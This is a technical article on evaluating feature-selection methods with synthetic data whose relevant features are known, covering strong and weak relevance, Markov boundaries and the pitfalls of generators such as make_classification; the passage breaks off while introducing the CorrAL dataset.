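# Evaluating feature-selection methods on synthetic data with known ground truth: design choices and their limits

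## What it means for a feature to be relevant

Feature selection means choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. Each column, or feature, records one input variable, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. The label is the output to predict, such as whether the patient has cancer. Many datasets have far more columns than examples. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives gene-expression studies as a typical case, with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 measurements on each. Dropping columns can reduce the computation a predictor needs, make it more accurate, and help people understand the process behind the data.

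Feature-selection methods fall into three families. A filter scores features before training, using only the data, for example by their correlation with the label. A wrapper trains a predictor repeatedly on different feature subsets and keeps the subset with the best measured accuracy. An embedded method selects features during training, as the lasso does by setting some coefficients of a linear model to exactly zero. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, cite a count of 129 new methods between 1990 and 2020, of which 55 were filters, 49 wrappers and 25 embedded methods. They note that wrappers tend to give the most accurate predictions, but that filters sometimes beat both other families and it is very hard to tell in advance which method will do best.

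On real data nobody knows the correct selection. A researcher can measure how well a predictor does with the chosen features, but quite different sets of features can predict equally well, so high accuracy does not show that a method found the ones that matter. Researchers therefore also test on artificial data. The designer of such a test decides which features will influence the label, writes a program or formula (the generator) that produces data accordingly, and checks whether a method finds these planted features. The list of right answers depends on what "relevant" means, and several sensible-sounding definitions give different lists for the same data.

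### Strong and weak relevance

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) argued in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* that relevance needs two degrees, and their definitions are standard. A feature is strongly relevant if it carries information about the label that all the other features together do not supply. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but is informative about the label when some of the other features are left out. It is irrelevant if it adds no information about the label, whichever other features are known.

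The exact version rests on conditional independence. The label Y is conditionally independent of a feature Xi, given a set of features S, when learning Xi does not change the label's probabilities for someone who already knows S:

P(Y | Xi, S) = P(Y | S), written Y ⊥ Xi | S.

Let Ri stand for all the features except Xi. Then, in the form that Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, use:

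- Xi is strongly relevant if Y ⊥ Xi | Ri is false.
- Xi is weakly relevant if Y ⊥ Xi | Ri is true, but Y ⊥ Xi | S is false for at least one set S drawn from Ri.
- Xi is irrelevant if Y ⊥ Xi | S is true for every S drawn from Ri, including the empty set and Ri itself.

The term "weakly relevant" is slightly misleading, because a weakly relevant feature can be a strong predictor. If a table contains the same column twice and the label equals that column, each copy predicts the label perfectly but is only weakly relevant, since the other copy can replace it.

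### The Correlated XOR example

John and colleagues tested the definitions on an artificial problem called Correlated XOR. It has five features, each 0 or 1. The label is Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. X4 is the negation of X2, and X5 is the negation of X3. That leaves eight possible cases, all equally likely.

| Case | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
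| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X1 is strongly relevant because cases 1 and 5 have different labels but match on every other feature. Someone who knew only X2, X3, X4 and X5 would have a 50% chance of guessing the label correctly, but if they also knew X1, they could determine it.

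X2 is not strongly relevant, because X4 always determines it, so no two rows of the table differ in X2 alone. But X2 is weakly relevant, as we can see by taking S = {X1}. If we know only that X1 = 0, the probability that Y = 1 is one half, and learning that X2 = 1 raises it to one. The same reasoning applies to X4.

X3 is a coin toss independent of X1, X2, X4 and the label. If S contains X5, then X3 is already known; otherwise, X3 is independent of everything in S and of the label. Knowing X3 therefore doesn't change the label's probabilities for any of the 16 possible sets S, so X3 is irrelevant. X5 is irrelevant by the same argument.

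Testing the features one at a time finds none of this. Of the four cases with X1 = 0, two have label 1, and so do two of the four cases with X1 = 1. The counts are the same for each of the other features. Any measure of association between one feature and the label is therefore zero, and a filter that ranks features individually cannot distinguish the indispensable X1 from the coin toss X3. The cause is an interaction, which means that the label depends on several features jointly in a way that the sum of their separate effects does not capture.

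Forward selection, which starts with no features and adds one at a time, has the same problem because no single feature improves the prediction on its own. Backward elimination, which starts with the full set and removes features, avoids it. John and colleagues tried both on a harder version of this task, in which the label is the parity of five random bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and five more random bits are irrelevant. Backward elimination cut the error from 50% to 0%, while forward selection brought no significant improvement.

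Correlated XOR also shows what was wrong with the older definitions. One counted a feature as relevant only if it appears in every Boolean formula for the label, so only X1 qualifies. Another counted a feature as relevant if its value by itself shifts the label's probabilities, so no feature qualifies. A third required only that knowing the feature change the joint probabilities of the label and the other features. All five features pass that test, including X3, which passes only because it determines X5. The fourth, strong relevance used alone, again gives only X1, although predicting the label also requires X2 or X4.

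John and colleagues conceded that exact negations are rare in nature, but ordinary data preparation creates the same redundancy. Analysts often turn a four-valued attribute such as colour into four yes/no columns. Any three of those columns determine the fourth, so none of them is strongly relevant, however much the label depends on colour.

### Two selection problems

"Find the relevant features" can mean two things. The minimal-optimal problem is to find a smallest set of features that allows the best possible prediction. The all-relevant problem is to find every strongly or weakly relevant feature. In Correlated XOR, the minimal-optimal problem has two correct answers, {X1, X2} and {X1, X4}, while the all-relevant problem has one, {X1, X2, X4}. A method that returns {X1, X4} has therefore solved the minimal-optimal problem but missed X2 in the all-relevant problem. If the designer counts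 only the features in the formula, {X1, X2}, as correct, the answer list omits X4 for the all-relevant problem and omits the second correct answer, {X1, X4}, for the minimal-optimal problem.

A dataset may have no strongly relevant features. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) gives the example of Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature-selection contest. Its label depends on a point's position in five dimensions, which the dataset records as five coordinates and fifteen linear combinations of them. Any one of these twenty columns can be computed from the other nineteen, so all twenty are weakly relevant.

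Which problem matters depends on the user. An engineer who wants a cheap, accurate predictor has a minimal-optimal problem and no use for duplicates. Nilsson and colleagues had biologists in mind for the all-relevant one. The genes that predict a disease best tend to be those with the cleanest measurements, and these need not be the most important biologically. Transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, are often present in such small amounts that instruments of the time measured them poorly, yet researchers have implicated many of them in cancer. (Even a complete list of relevant genes would not be a list of causes. A gene can carry information about a disease without helping to bring it about.)

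The all-relevant problem is also much harder. Nilsson and colleagues proved that for any feature and any set S of the others, some distribution exists in which the feature is informative given exactly S and given no other set. Without further assumptions about the distribution, a method must therefore try every set. With 30 features, that means 2^29 sets, more than 500 million, for each feature. Fast methods exist for narrower classes of distribution, such as jointly Gaussian data, but those classes exclude XOR-like interactions. Designers of synthetic data can often identify the weakly relevant features without any search, because they specified the distribution themselves.

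### When every combination of values can occur

The minimal-optimal problem is simpler when the distribution is strictly positive. Nilsson and colleagues call a distribution strictly positive if every combination of feature values can occur (for continuous features, if the density is above zero almost everywhere) and if exact ties, where both classes have probability one half, have probability zero. Correlated XOR is not strictly positive because only 8 of the 32 combinations occur.

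Their results concern the Markov boundary of the label, a minimal set of features M such that, once M is known, the remaining features add no information about the label (Y ⊥ all other features | M). A strictly positive distribution has exactly one Markov boundary, a result they take from earlier work. They proved that this boundary consists of exactly the strongly relevant features, and that the best possible classifier, which always predicts the more probable class, never needs a weakly relevant feature.

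To prove the second result, suppose that changing one feature while holding the others fixed sometimes flips the best classifier's decision. The classifier predicts the more probable class, so a flip means that the probability of class 1 has crossed one half. The feature therefore changes the label's probabilities even with all the others known, which makes it strongly relevant. The argument fails if the changed combination of feature values can never occur, because a classifier can assign either class to such a combination and still be the best.

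Correlated XOR has two Markov boundaries, {X1, X2} and {X1, X4}, so every perfect classifier needs one of the weakly relevant features, X2 or X4, as well as X1. Tran (2026), in *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples*, gives the rule for such cases. When the features fully determine the label, the strongly relevant features are those that all the Markov boundaries share, which here is only X1. A little noise in X4 and X5 leaves a single Markov boundary. If X4 is the negation of X2 in nine cases out of ten and a copy of it in the tenth, and X5 is related to X3 in the same way, all 32 combinations of feature values occur. X4 then no longer determines X2, so X2 becomes strongly relevant, X4 stays weakly relevant, and {X1, X2} is the only Markov boundary.

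Nilsson and colleagues argued that the condition holds in most real problems, because physical measurement adds noise to everything. Their argument is persuasive for measured quantities, but much less so for columns computed from other columns, such as totals or the yes/no colour columns above. Generators can easily produce computed columns.

Noise also makes it risky to call a feature redundant, because a noisy copy of another feature can look much like a noisy copy of the label. In a ten-feature example from Nilsson and colleagues, five features equal the label's value (−1 or +1) plus noise, and each of the other five equals one of the first five plus further noise. The second five correlate with the label but are only weakly relevant, because they add no information about it once the first five are known. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a similar-looking pair in which both features equal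 the label's value plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. Each feature adds information about the label that the other lacks, so both are strongly relevant. With equally common classes, the best classifier errs on about 16% of cases with one feature and about 8% with both.

Weakly relevant features don't harm an ideal classifier, which can ignore them, but they do harm one trained on limited data. In the ten-feature example, Nilsson and colleagues found that a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier) made fewer errors when trained on the five strongly relevant features than on all ten. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for numerical labels on 3,450 artificial datasets, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. Keeping only the true Markov boundary reduced the median prediction error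 by 35% for ridge regression, which does not select features, by 24% for a neural network, and by 2% for the lasso, which already discards features.

### A strongly relevant feature that the best classifier ignores

It would be natural to expect the converse, that the best classifier needs every strongly relevant feature. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, wrote that it does. Nilsson and colleagues refuted them with a single feature X that takes values between 0 and 1, and the rule

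p(y = 1 | x) = x/2.

X is strongly relevant because the probability of class 1 rises from zero at x = 0 to one half at x = 1. Since that probability never exceeds one half, the best classifier always predicts the other class, regardless of X. If X is uniformly distributed, this classifier errs a quarter of the time, and using X cannot lower that error rate.

X does improve a forecast of probabilities, so someone who wants to know whether the risk is 5% or 45% needs X. Nilsson and colleagues show that the features relevant to the probabilities are exactly the strongly relevant ones. A strongly relevant feature can be unnecessary only when the goal is a yes/no decision rather than a probability.

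Two definitions of strong relevance are in use, and the choice between them can change how a method is scored. Kohavi and John define strong relevance by conditional independence, but in the same article they also describe a strongly relevant feature as one whose removal makes the best classifier perform worse. If performance means accuracy, X is strongly relevant under the first definition and irrelevant under the second. A method that keeps only features that raise accuracy is right to drop X, but a designer using the conditional-independence definition would mark it wrong. From here on, strong relevance always has the conditional-independence meaning.

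### Relevance to a model

So far relevance has been a property of the data distribution. One can also ask which features a particular trained model uses. Nilsson and colleagues define a feature as relevant to a classifier g if

P( g(Xi, Ri) ≠ g(Xi′, Ri) ) > 0,

where Xi′ is a fresh random draw from the same column. In words: redraw the feature's value, leave everything else in the row alone, and see whether the output ever changes.

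In *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017) insist on distinguishing this from relevance to the label, and Correlated XOR shows why. Each of the following models classifies all eight cases correctly.

| Model | Features relevant to the model |
|---|---|
| X1 XOR X2 | X1, X2 |
| X1 XOR (NOT X4) | X1, X4 |
| X1 XOR X2, with the answer flipped whenever X3 = X5 | X1, X2, X3, X5 |

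X4 is weakly relevant to the label and irrelevant to the first model. X3 and X5 are irrelevant to the label in the strictest sense, but they are relevant to the third model. That model flips its output when X3 equals X5, which never happens in the data. If X3 is redrawn independently, it equals X5 half the time, and the output changes. Accuracy on data from this distribution cannot distinguish the three models. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a version with continuous values, in which two features and the label are all equal and the model averages the two features. Neither feature adds information about the label once the other is known, but the model depends on both.

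Limited data, like identical or mirrored columns, can cause such mismatches. Kohavi and John trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. Five of the tree's fifteen internal nodes tested irrelevant features. The tree's error rate was 24.3%, compared with 11.1% when they supplied only the relevant features.

Restricting the model's form can produce the opposite mismatch, where the best allowed model ignores strongly relevant features. Suppose the label is (X1 AND X2) OR X3, where the three features are independent fair bits. All three are strongly relevant. But if the model must be a plain conjunction, such as "X1 AND X3", the best choice is X3 alone, which is right in 87.5% of cases. Adding X1 or X2 makes it less accurate.

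The two kinds of relevance can therefore lead to different explanations of a model's predictions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examined this for attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to a model's prediction. They concluded that the right choice depends on the application, using credit-risk modelling and biological discovery as contrasting cases. Planting features in a dataset determines their relevance to the label, but not which of them a model trained on that dataset will use.

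## Building data with strong, weak and irrelevant features

A generator has to produce a table of data together with the correct status of every column. Designers usually work in this order:

1. Draw the features that will influence the label.
2. Choose the function that turns them into a label, with or without noise.
3. Add redundant features, computed from the ones already there.
4. Add irrelevant features.
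5. Check every feature's status against the definitions.

The last step is needed because a column added in step 3 can change the status of the features drawn in step 1. It is easy to skip because designers may think they already know the answers.

Without redundant features, little can go wrong. One function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, draws ten independent features from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.make_sparse_uncorrelated*, the label is

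Y = X1 + 2·X2 − 2·X3 − 1.5·X4.

Every combination of values can occur, so X1 to X4 are all strongly relevant. The other six features are independent of all other variables, so they are irrelevant. With no weakly relevant features, the minimal-optimal and all-relevant problems have the same answer, {X1, X2, X3, X4}, so this dataset cannot show which of the two problems a method solves.

Some generators choose the label first and then draw features to suit it. An R function, *create.linear.toy.data*, picks Y = 1 or Y = −1 with equal probability and fills 202 columns. With probability 0.7, it draws X1, X2 and X3 from normal distributions centred on Y, 2Y and 3Y, and X4, X5 and X6 from the standard normal. Otherwise the two groups swap roles. The remaining 196 columns are noise. To find each column's status, we have to turn the recipe round and compute the label's probabilities from the features.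 Writing A = X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3 and B = X4 + 2·X5 + 3·X6, the odds of Y = 1 against Y = −1 are

(0.7·e^A + 0.3·e^B) / (0.7·e^(−A) + 0.3·e^(−B)).

The odds rise with A and with B, so all six features affect them. Every combination of values is possible here too, so all six are strongly relevant.

### How make_classification works

The best-known generator with redundant features is scikit-learn's *make_classification*. By default it produces 100 rows and 20 columns: two "informative" features, two "redundant" ones and sixteen random ones, with two classes. The source code, scikit-learn's *_samples_generator.py*, works as follows:

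1. It sets up a cube with one dimension for each informative feature (a square, by default) and assigns each cluster of points its own corner. The clusters take class labels in turn, so each class gets the same number, by default two.
2. It draws the informative features from the standard normal distribution. It then multiplies each cluster's points by a random matrix, which gives the cluster its own pattern of correlations, and moves them to the cluster's corner.
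3. It computes each redundant feature as a weighted sum of the informative ones, with random weights between −1 and 1. It adds no noise.
4. If the user asks for repeated features, it copies randomly chosen informative or redundant columns.
5. It fills the remaining columns with standard normal noise.
6. It gives 1% of the rows a random label, which may equal the old one, and shuffles the rows and columns. The user can also have it shift and rescale the columns.

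The documentation credits the algorithm to Isabelle Guyon, who designed it to generate the contest dataset Madelon.

With redundant and repeated features switched off, the informative features meet the definition of strongly relevant, and the random ones meet the definition of irrelevant. This is because each cluster has its own random correlations, so the class probabilities depend on every informative feature, and every combination of values can occur. Random relabelling does not change this. If a fraction f of the rows get a random label from K classes, a class probability p becomes (1 − f)·p + f/K. Unless f is 1, two probabilities are equal after relabelling exactly when they were equal before, so relabelling preserves every conditional independence.

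### Why a redundant column can leave nothing strongly relevant

Suppose there are three informative features and one redundant one,

X4 = a·X1 + b·X2 + c·X3,

with none of the weights equal to zero. It would be natural to list X1, X2 and X3 as strongly relevant and X4 as weakly relevant. But the equation also runs backwards:

X1 = (X4 − b·X2 − c·X3) / a.

All four features are weakly relevant. X2, X3 and X4 together determine X1 exactly, so X1 adds no information once they are known and is not strongly relevant. The same goes for X2 and X3. X1 is still relevant because it is informative about the label given S = {X2, X3}, as it was before X4 was added. X4 is equally informative given S, because it then determines X1.

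If c were zero, X3 would not appear in the equation and would stay strongly relevant. But make_classification draws its weights from a continuous range, so the chance of getting exactly zero is negligible. A single redundant column therefore leaves the dataset without a strongly relevant feature.

Redundant columns also increase the number of correct answers to the minimal-optimal problem. With X4 in the table, any three of the four columns determine the fourth, so four different sets of three are the smallest that allow the best possible prediction. The default settings give two informative and two redundant columns, and any two of these determine the rest, so six pairs are correct. With Madelon's five informative and fifteen redundant columns, there are 15,504 correct sets of five.

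Since version 1.7, make_classification can label each column as "informative", "redundant", "repeated" or "random". These labels record how the function generated each column. A researcher who reads "informative" as strongly relevant and "redundant" as weakly relevant will mark correct answers wrong. On default data, for example, a method that returns just the two "redundant" columns solves the minimal-optimal problem but scores zero against the "informative" list.

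Repeated features affect the relevance of fewer columns. With one repeated column and no redundant ones, the original and its copy are both weakly relevant, while the other informative features stay strongly relevant. The description labels the original "informative" and the copy "repeated" but doesn't record which column the program copied. The designer can find the pair by looking for identical columns or, if the program has also given each column a random shift and scale, for a correlation of exactly 1.

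To put strong and weak features in the same table, a designer has to build the redundant columns from only some of the planted features. The example generator in the documentation of fastcan, a Python feature-selection library, takes separate lists of "dependent" and "independent" informative features. fastcan's *Feature redundancy* defines linear redundancy in the same exact sense as above, with a redundant feature equal to a weighted sum of other features plus a constant. If a designer builds the redundant columns only from the dependent features, and the label depends on both lists, the independent features stay strongly relevant, while the dependent features and the redundant columns become weakly relevant.

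### Replacing a planted feature by a group

Another solution is to replace a planted feature with several substitutes. In *FRI*, Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019) built their test data this way. Their feature-selection method, also called FRI, reports the range of weights a feature can take across linear classifiers of about equal quality. To build the data, they first generate a random vector of weights, which defines a flat boundary through the space of planted features. They sample points in that space and assign each point a class according to its side of the boundary. They then replace some of the planted features with groups of highly correlated ones and add irrelevant features drawn from the standard normal distribution. They write that the group members "achieve weak relevance by definition".

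Whether they do depends on how the members relate to the feature they replace. Suppose the boundary uses X1, X2 and X3, and the designer replaces X3 with three columns, G1, G2 and G3.

The claim is right if each column is a shifted or rescaled copy of X3. Any one of the three then determines the other two, so none is strongly relevant, but each is informative about the label when the other two are left out. X1 and X2 remain strongly relevant because no other column contains information about them.

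Highly correlated columns can still be strongly relevant if neither fully determines the other. Suppose the designer splits X3 into two parts, G1 + G2 = X3, that have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the label depends on their sum. G2 leaves 19% of G1's variance unexplained (1 − 0.9²), and the same is true in reverse. Both parts are strongly relevant because this unexplained variation can change the label.

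The written recipe, which replaces a feature by "its linear combination", could describe any of these cases. But in a worked example with eight features, Pfannschmidt and colleagues describe the three weakly relevant ones as perfectly correlated once normalized, which makes them copies. In the forerunner of the FRI study, Göpfert and colleagues also made pairs of weakly relevant features by duplicating a strongly relevant one. The designers' labels are correct for groups of copies like these.

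A group also needs at least two members, because a lone substitute is strongly relevant when no other column makes it redundant. If the designer replaces several planted features with mixtures of them, there must be more mixtures than removed features. Two mixtures of two removed features are normally both strongly relevant, because neither determines the other and predicting the label requires both. Adding a third mixture makes all three weakly relevant, because any two determine the remaining one.

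The FRI study generated 50 datasets of each of five types, all with 30 features and 500 rows. The table gives the number of features of each kind built into the data, followed by the average number that FRI classified as strongly and weakly relevant.

| Type | Planted strong | Planted weak | Irrelevant | FRI's strong | FRI's weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim1 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Sim2 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
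| Sim3 | 4 | 0 | 26 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Sim4 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Sim5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.0 | 19.9 |

In Sim1 and Sim2, FRI found on average one fewer weakly relevant feature than the designers had included, and in Sim1 it found about one more strongly relevant feature. FRI may have made mistakes, but the same shift would occur if a group of weakly relevant features had only one member. That feature would actually be strongly relevant, so the ground-truth list would be wrong. Only checking the generated columns could show which explanation is correct.

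The same researchers published their generator as a Python package, arfs_gen, where "arfs" stands for all-relevant feature selection. PyPI's *All Relevant Feature Selection Generator Library (ARFS-Gen)* describes how the user chooses the total number of columns and how many should be strongly relevant, redundant or repeated, and the package fills the rest with random features. FRI's *Quick start guide* uses a similar generator, included with FRI, to create a dataset with 300 rows and two features each that are strongly relevant, weakly relevant and irrelevant. FRI gives both weakly relevant features a range of weights that starts at 0, meaning that a good classifier can do without either one. Fixing one feature's weight at 0 raises the lower end of the other's range to 0.256, so a good classifier must then use the other feature.

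A pair of copies should behave this way, but this behavior doesn't prove that the columns are copies. The user in that example allowed classifiers with up to 20% more training loss than the best one, so FRI could also classify a feature as weakly relevant when its partner is only a near-copy.

In *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies*, Pfannschmidt and Hammer (2020) extended the construction to classes that no linear boundary can separate. They generated the informative features with make_classification, using two clusters per class, and then used their own generator to derive the weakly relevant features from these. One of their datasets has four strongly relevant, ten weakly relevant and six irrelevant features. If they had used make_classification to generate ten redundant features and kept all the informative ones, the dataset would have had no strongly relevant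 features.

Descriptions of such data need care, because small differences in wording imply different answer lists. Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Relevance Determination for Ordinal Regression in the Context of Feature Redundancies*, adapted the generator to labels with five ordered classes. In one place they describe the weakly relevant features as linear combinations of the strongly relevant ones. Taken literally, this leaves the original features in the table, as make_classification does, and it would be wrong to call them strongly relevant. But one of their datasets has six weakly relevant features and no strongly relevant ones, which is possible only if they removed the original features. A shorter paper on the same method, *Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression* (2019), does describe replacing the original features.

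Random boundary weights also create a practical problem, because some may be close to zero. Suppose the label is the sign of X1 + 0.05·X2, where both features are independent standard normals. X2 is strongly relevant, but it changes the sign in only 1.6% of rows. That is two or three rows in a dataset of 150, the size of several datasets used by Pfannschmidt and Hammer. A designer can avoid such features by setting a minimum absolute value for the weights.

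### Exact copies, noisy copies and noisy readings

Noise can change whether a feature is strong, weak or irrelevant, depending on which columns receive it. Let Z be a standard normal variable and let the label be Z plus independent noise. We can construct the table's two features, X1 and X2, in three ways.

**Two exact copies.** X1 and X2 both equal Z. Each makes the other unnecessary, so both are weakly relevant.

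**The original and a noisy copy.** X1 equals Z, and X2 equals Z plus independent noise with variance 0.25. X1 is strongly relevant because it removes the uncertainty about Z that remains when only X2 is known. X2 is weakly relevant because it carries information about Z, but none beyond what X1 provides.

**Two noisy readings.** X1 and X2 each equal Z plus independent noise with variance 0.25, like two measurements of the same quantity with an imperfect instrument. Z itself is not in the table. As in Guyon and Elisseeff's pair, both features are strongly relevant.

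To put numbers on this, we can use the fact that for normal variables precision (one divided by the variance) adds up. Before any reading, Z has variance 1 and so precision 1. Each reading has noise variance 0.25 and adds a precision of 4. After one reading the precision is 5, so the best estimate of Z has an error variance of 1/5 = 0.2. After two it is 9, and the error variance falls to 1/9, or about 0.111. The best estimate weights each reading by its share of the total precision:

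estimate of Z = (4/9)·X1 + (4/9)·X2 ≈ 0.444·(X1 + X2).

| Construction | Error variance from X1 alone | From X2 alone | From both | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both weak |
| Original and noisy copy | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | X1 strong, X2 weak |
| Two noisy readings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 | Both strong |

Both constructions can produce the same correlation between the two features. The original and its noisy copy have a correlation of 0.894, and so do two noisy readings if the noise variance of each is about 0.118. A designer who lists a feature as redundant because it correlates at 0.9 with another may therefore be wrong.

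The noisy copy suggests a simple fix for make_classification, which is to add independent noise only to the redundant columns. X4 is then a noisy version of a·X1 + b·X2 + c·X3, so the other columns no longer determine X1 exactly. X1, X2 and X3 become strongly relevant and X4 stays weakly relevant, as the designer intended. But the noise has to be large enough to matter. Suppose the noise in the label has variance 1 and the noise in the copy of Z has variance 0.01. Using the original as well as the copy lowers the error variance of a forecast of the label only from 1.0099 to 1. The original is strongly relevant by definition, but this difference is too small to detect in a small dataset.

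Adding noise to every column turns copies into noisy readings, which can make weakly relevant features strongly relevant. In their study of ordered classes, Pfannschmidt and colleagues made their datasets harder by adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the features (the variance of 0.25 used above). If each column received its own noise after the labels were fixed, as their description suggests, the features they had planted as weakly relevant became strongly relevant. This does not affect their published scores, because they counted both kinds of feature as correct, but a score for telling the two kinds apart on the noisy data would have been wrong.

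One of their results fits this account. They compared FRI with a selection procedure based on the elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features. On a dataset with one strongly relevant feature and twenty weakly relevant ones, the elastic net found 15% of the relevant features without noise and 40% with it. They suggested that the model needed more of the correlated features to regain the information lost to noise, as would be expected if those features were no longer redundant. But on a similar dataset that also had twenty irrelevant features, the share fell from 41% without noise to 35% with it.

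### Columns that only look irrelevant

A column of fresh random numbers is irrelevant, but a column's absence from the label's formula does not guarantee that it is.

The same scikit-learn source file contains make_regression, which generates numerical labels from a weighted sum of some of the features. A comment in the code describes the remaining features as uncorrelated with the label, which is true by default because all the features are independent. But the effective_rank option gives the features the kind of correlations often found in real data. The features left out of the sum then generally correlate with those in it, and so with the label. This makes them weakly relevant, so a method for the all-relevant problem is correct to select them.

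Reusing a noise column causes a similar mistake. Suppose a designer keeps a noise column N in the table as an irrelevant feature and also uses it to make a noisy copy of X1, X4 = X1 + N. Then X1 = X4 − N, so X4 and N together determine X1. N is now weakly relevant, and X1 is no longer strongly relevant.

### Checking small discrete datasets

When the features take only a few values, a program can check the definitions directly. It lists every possible row with its probability, then compares P(Y | Xi, S) with P(Y | S) for each feature Xi and each set S of the other features. With ten yes/no features there are at most 1,024 combinations of values and 512 sets per feature, which a computer handles easily. The program should use exact fractions, since rounding errors can make equal probabilities look different.

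Even tiny examples can give surprising results. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, with two possible redundant columns and two possible labels.

| X1 | X2 | X1 OR X2 | X1 XOR X2 | Label A: X1 AND X2 | Label B: X1 AND (NOT X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the designer adds the XOR column, any two of the three features determine the third. As with the exact linear combination, all three are weakly relevant, whichever label the designer uses.

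With the OR column, the relevance of X1 depends on the label. For label A, X1 and X2 are both strongly relevant. When X2 = 1, the OR column is always 1 and gives no information about X1, which decides the label. For label B, X1 matters only when X2 = 0, and the OR column then equals X1 and can replace it, so X1 is only weakly relevant. X2 remains strongly relevant, because when X1 = 1 the OR column is always 1 and X2 decides the label. The same features therefore have different correct lists in the two datasets, so a designer has to check the features and the label together.

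### Checking Gaussian and other continuous data

For jointly Gaussian data, a designer can replace the search by a short calculation, because conditional independence is equivalent to a conditional covariance of zero. With two features,

Cov(X1, Y | X2) = Cov(X1, Y) − Cov(X1, X2) · Cov(X2, Y) / Var(X2).

For the two noisy readings, all the covariances are 1 and each feature has variance 1.25, so the result is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. Since this is not zero, X1 is strongly relevant, and by symmetry so is X2. For the original and its noisy copy, the result for the copy is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the copy is not strongly relevant.

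With more features, the designer computes the weights of the best linear prediction of the label from all of them:

weights = Σ⁻¹ · k,

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the features and k is the list of their covariances with the label. A feature is strongly relevant exactly when its weight is not zero. The two noisy readings get weights of 0.444 each, while the original and its noisy copy get 1 and 0. The designer should use the true covariances, which follow from the recipe, because estimates from a sample are almost never exactly zero.

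If Σ has no inverse, some columns are exact linear combinations of others. The designer can then look for coefficients that make a weighted sum of the columns constant. In the earlier example, the coefficients are a, b, c and −1, since a·X1 + b·X2 + c·X3 − X4 is always zero. Any column with a nonzero coefficient in such a sum can be computed from the others, so it is not strongly relevant. This part of the check does not require Gaussian data, so it also works for make_classification.

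The designer can also check the finished table for redundant features, as long as it has more rows than columns, by predicting each column from all the others with linear regression and looking for perfect predictions. In R, the `redun` function automates a more flexible version that also transforms the variables. Only a perfect prediction rules out strong relevance, so a column that the others predict with 99% accuracy may still be strongly relevant.

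Separating weakly relevant from irrelevant features takes one more step. In Gaussian data, a feature is relevant if its covariance with the label is nonzero, and irrelevant if its covariances with the label and every other feature are all zero. If a feature is uncorrelated with the label but correlated with other features, the designer has to test whether it depends on the label given sets of those features.

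For other continuous data, the designer can often identify the strongly relevant features from the formula for the label's probabilities. If every combination of feature values can occur, a feature is strongly relevant when changing it alone can change those probabilities. The formula must use only columns in the table. For the noisy readings, the recipe defines the label in terms of the hidden variable Z, so the designer must first work out the label's distribution given X1 and X2.

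When none of these calculations is possible, the designer can generate a very large sample, train a model with and without a feature, and compare the errors in its predicted probabilities. This is the weakest check, because it depends on the model and cannot distinguish a tiny effect from none. Pfannschmidt and Hammer's method similarly classifies features by training random forests (collections of decision trees) with and without each candidate. On their eight datasets with flat boundaries, which had only 150 to 2,000 rows, an average of 26% of the features it classified as strongly relevant were not listed as strongly relevant by the designers. A designer can generate far more rows, which reduces the random error but not the dependence on the model.

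After the check, the answer list should record each feature's status and which features can replace one another. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that there is usually more than one way to divide weakly relevant features into redundant and non-redundant ones. With two copies of a feature, for example, either can count as the redundant one. The list can record the copies as a pair, with one needed for the minimal-optimal problem and both for the all-relevant problem. For make_classification with three informative columns and one redundant one, the correct answer should be any three of the four for the minimal-optimal problem and all four for the all-relevant problem.

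## Setting the difficulty: sample size, noise, redundancy and interaction

A dataset with known relevant features is still a poor test if every method finds them or none does, because the scores then cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. Designers control the difficulty through the shape of the function used to generate the label, the interactions in it, the numbers of rows and irrelevant features, the noise, and the correlation between features. Each setting can make the task harder for particular kinds of method, and designers can usually predict which ones.

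### CorrAL, a trap for step-by-step methods

John and colleagues designed a small dataset, CorrAL, to mislead methods that pick one feature at a time. Four features, A0, A1, B0 and B1, are independent fair bits, and the label is

Y = (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1).

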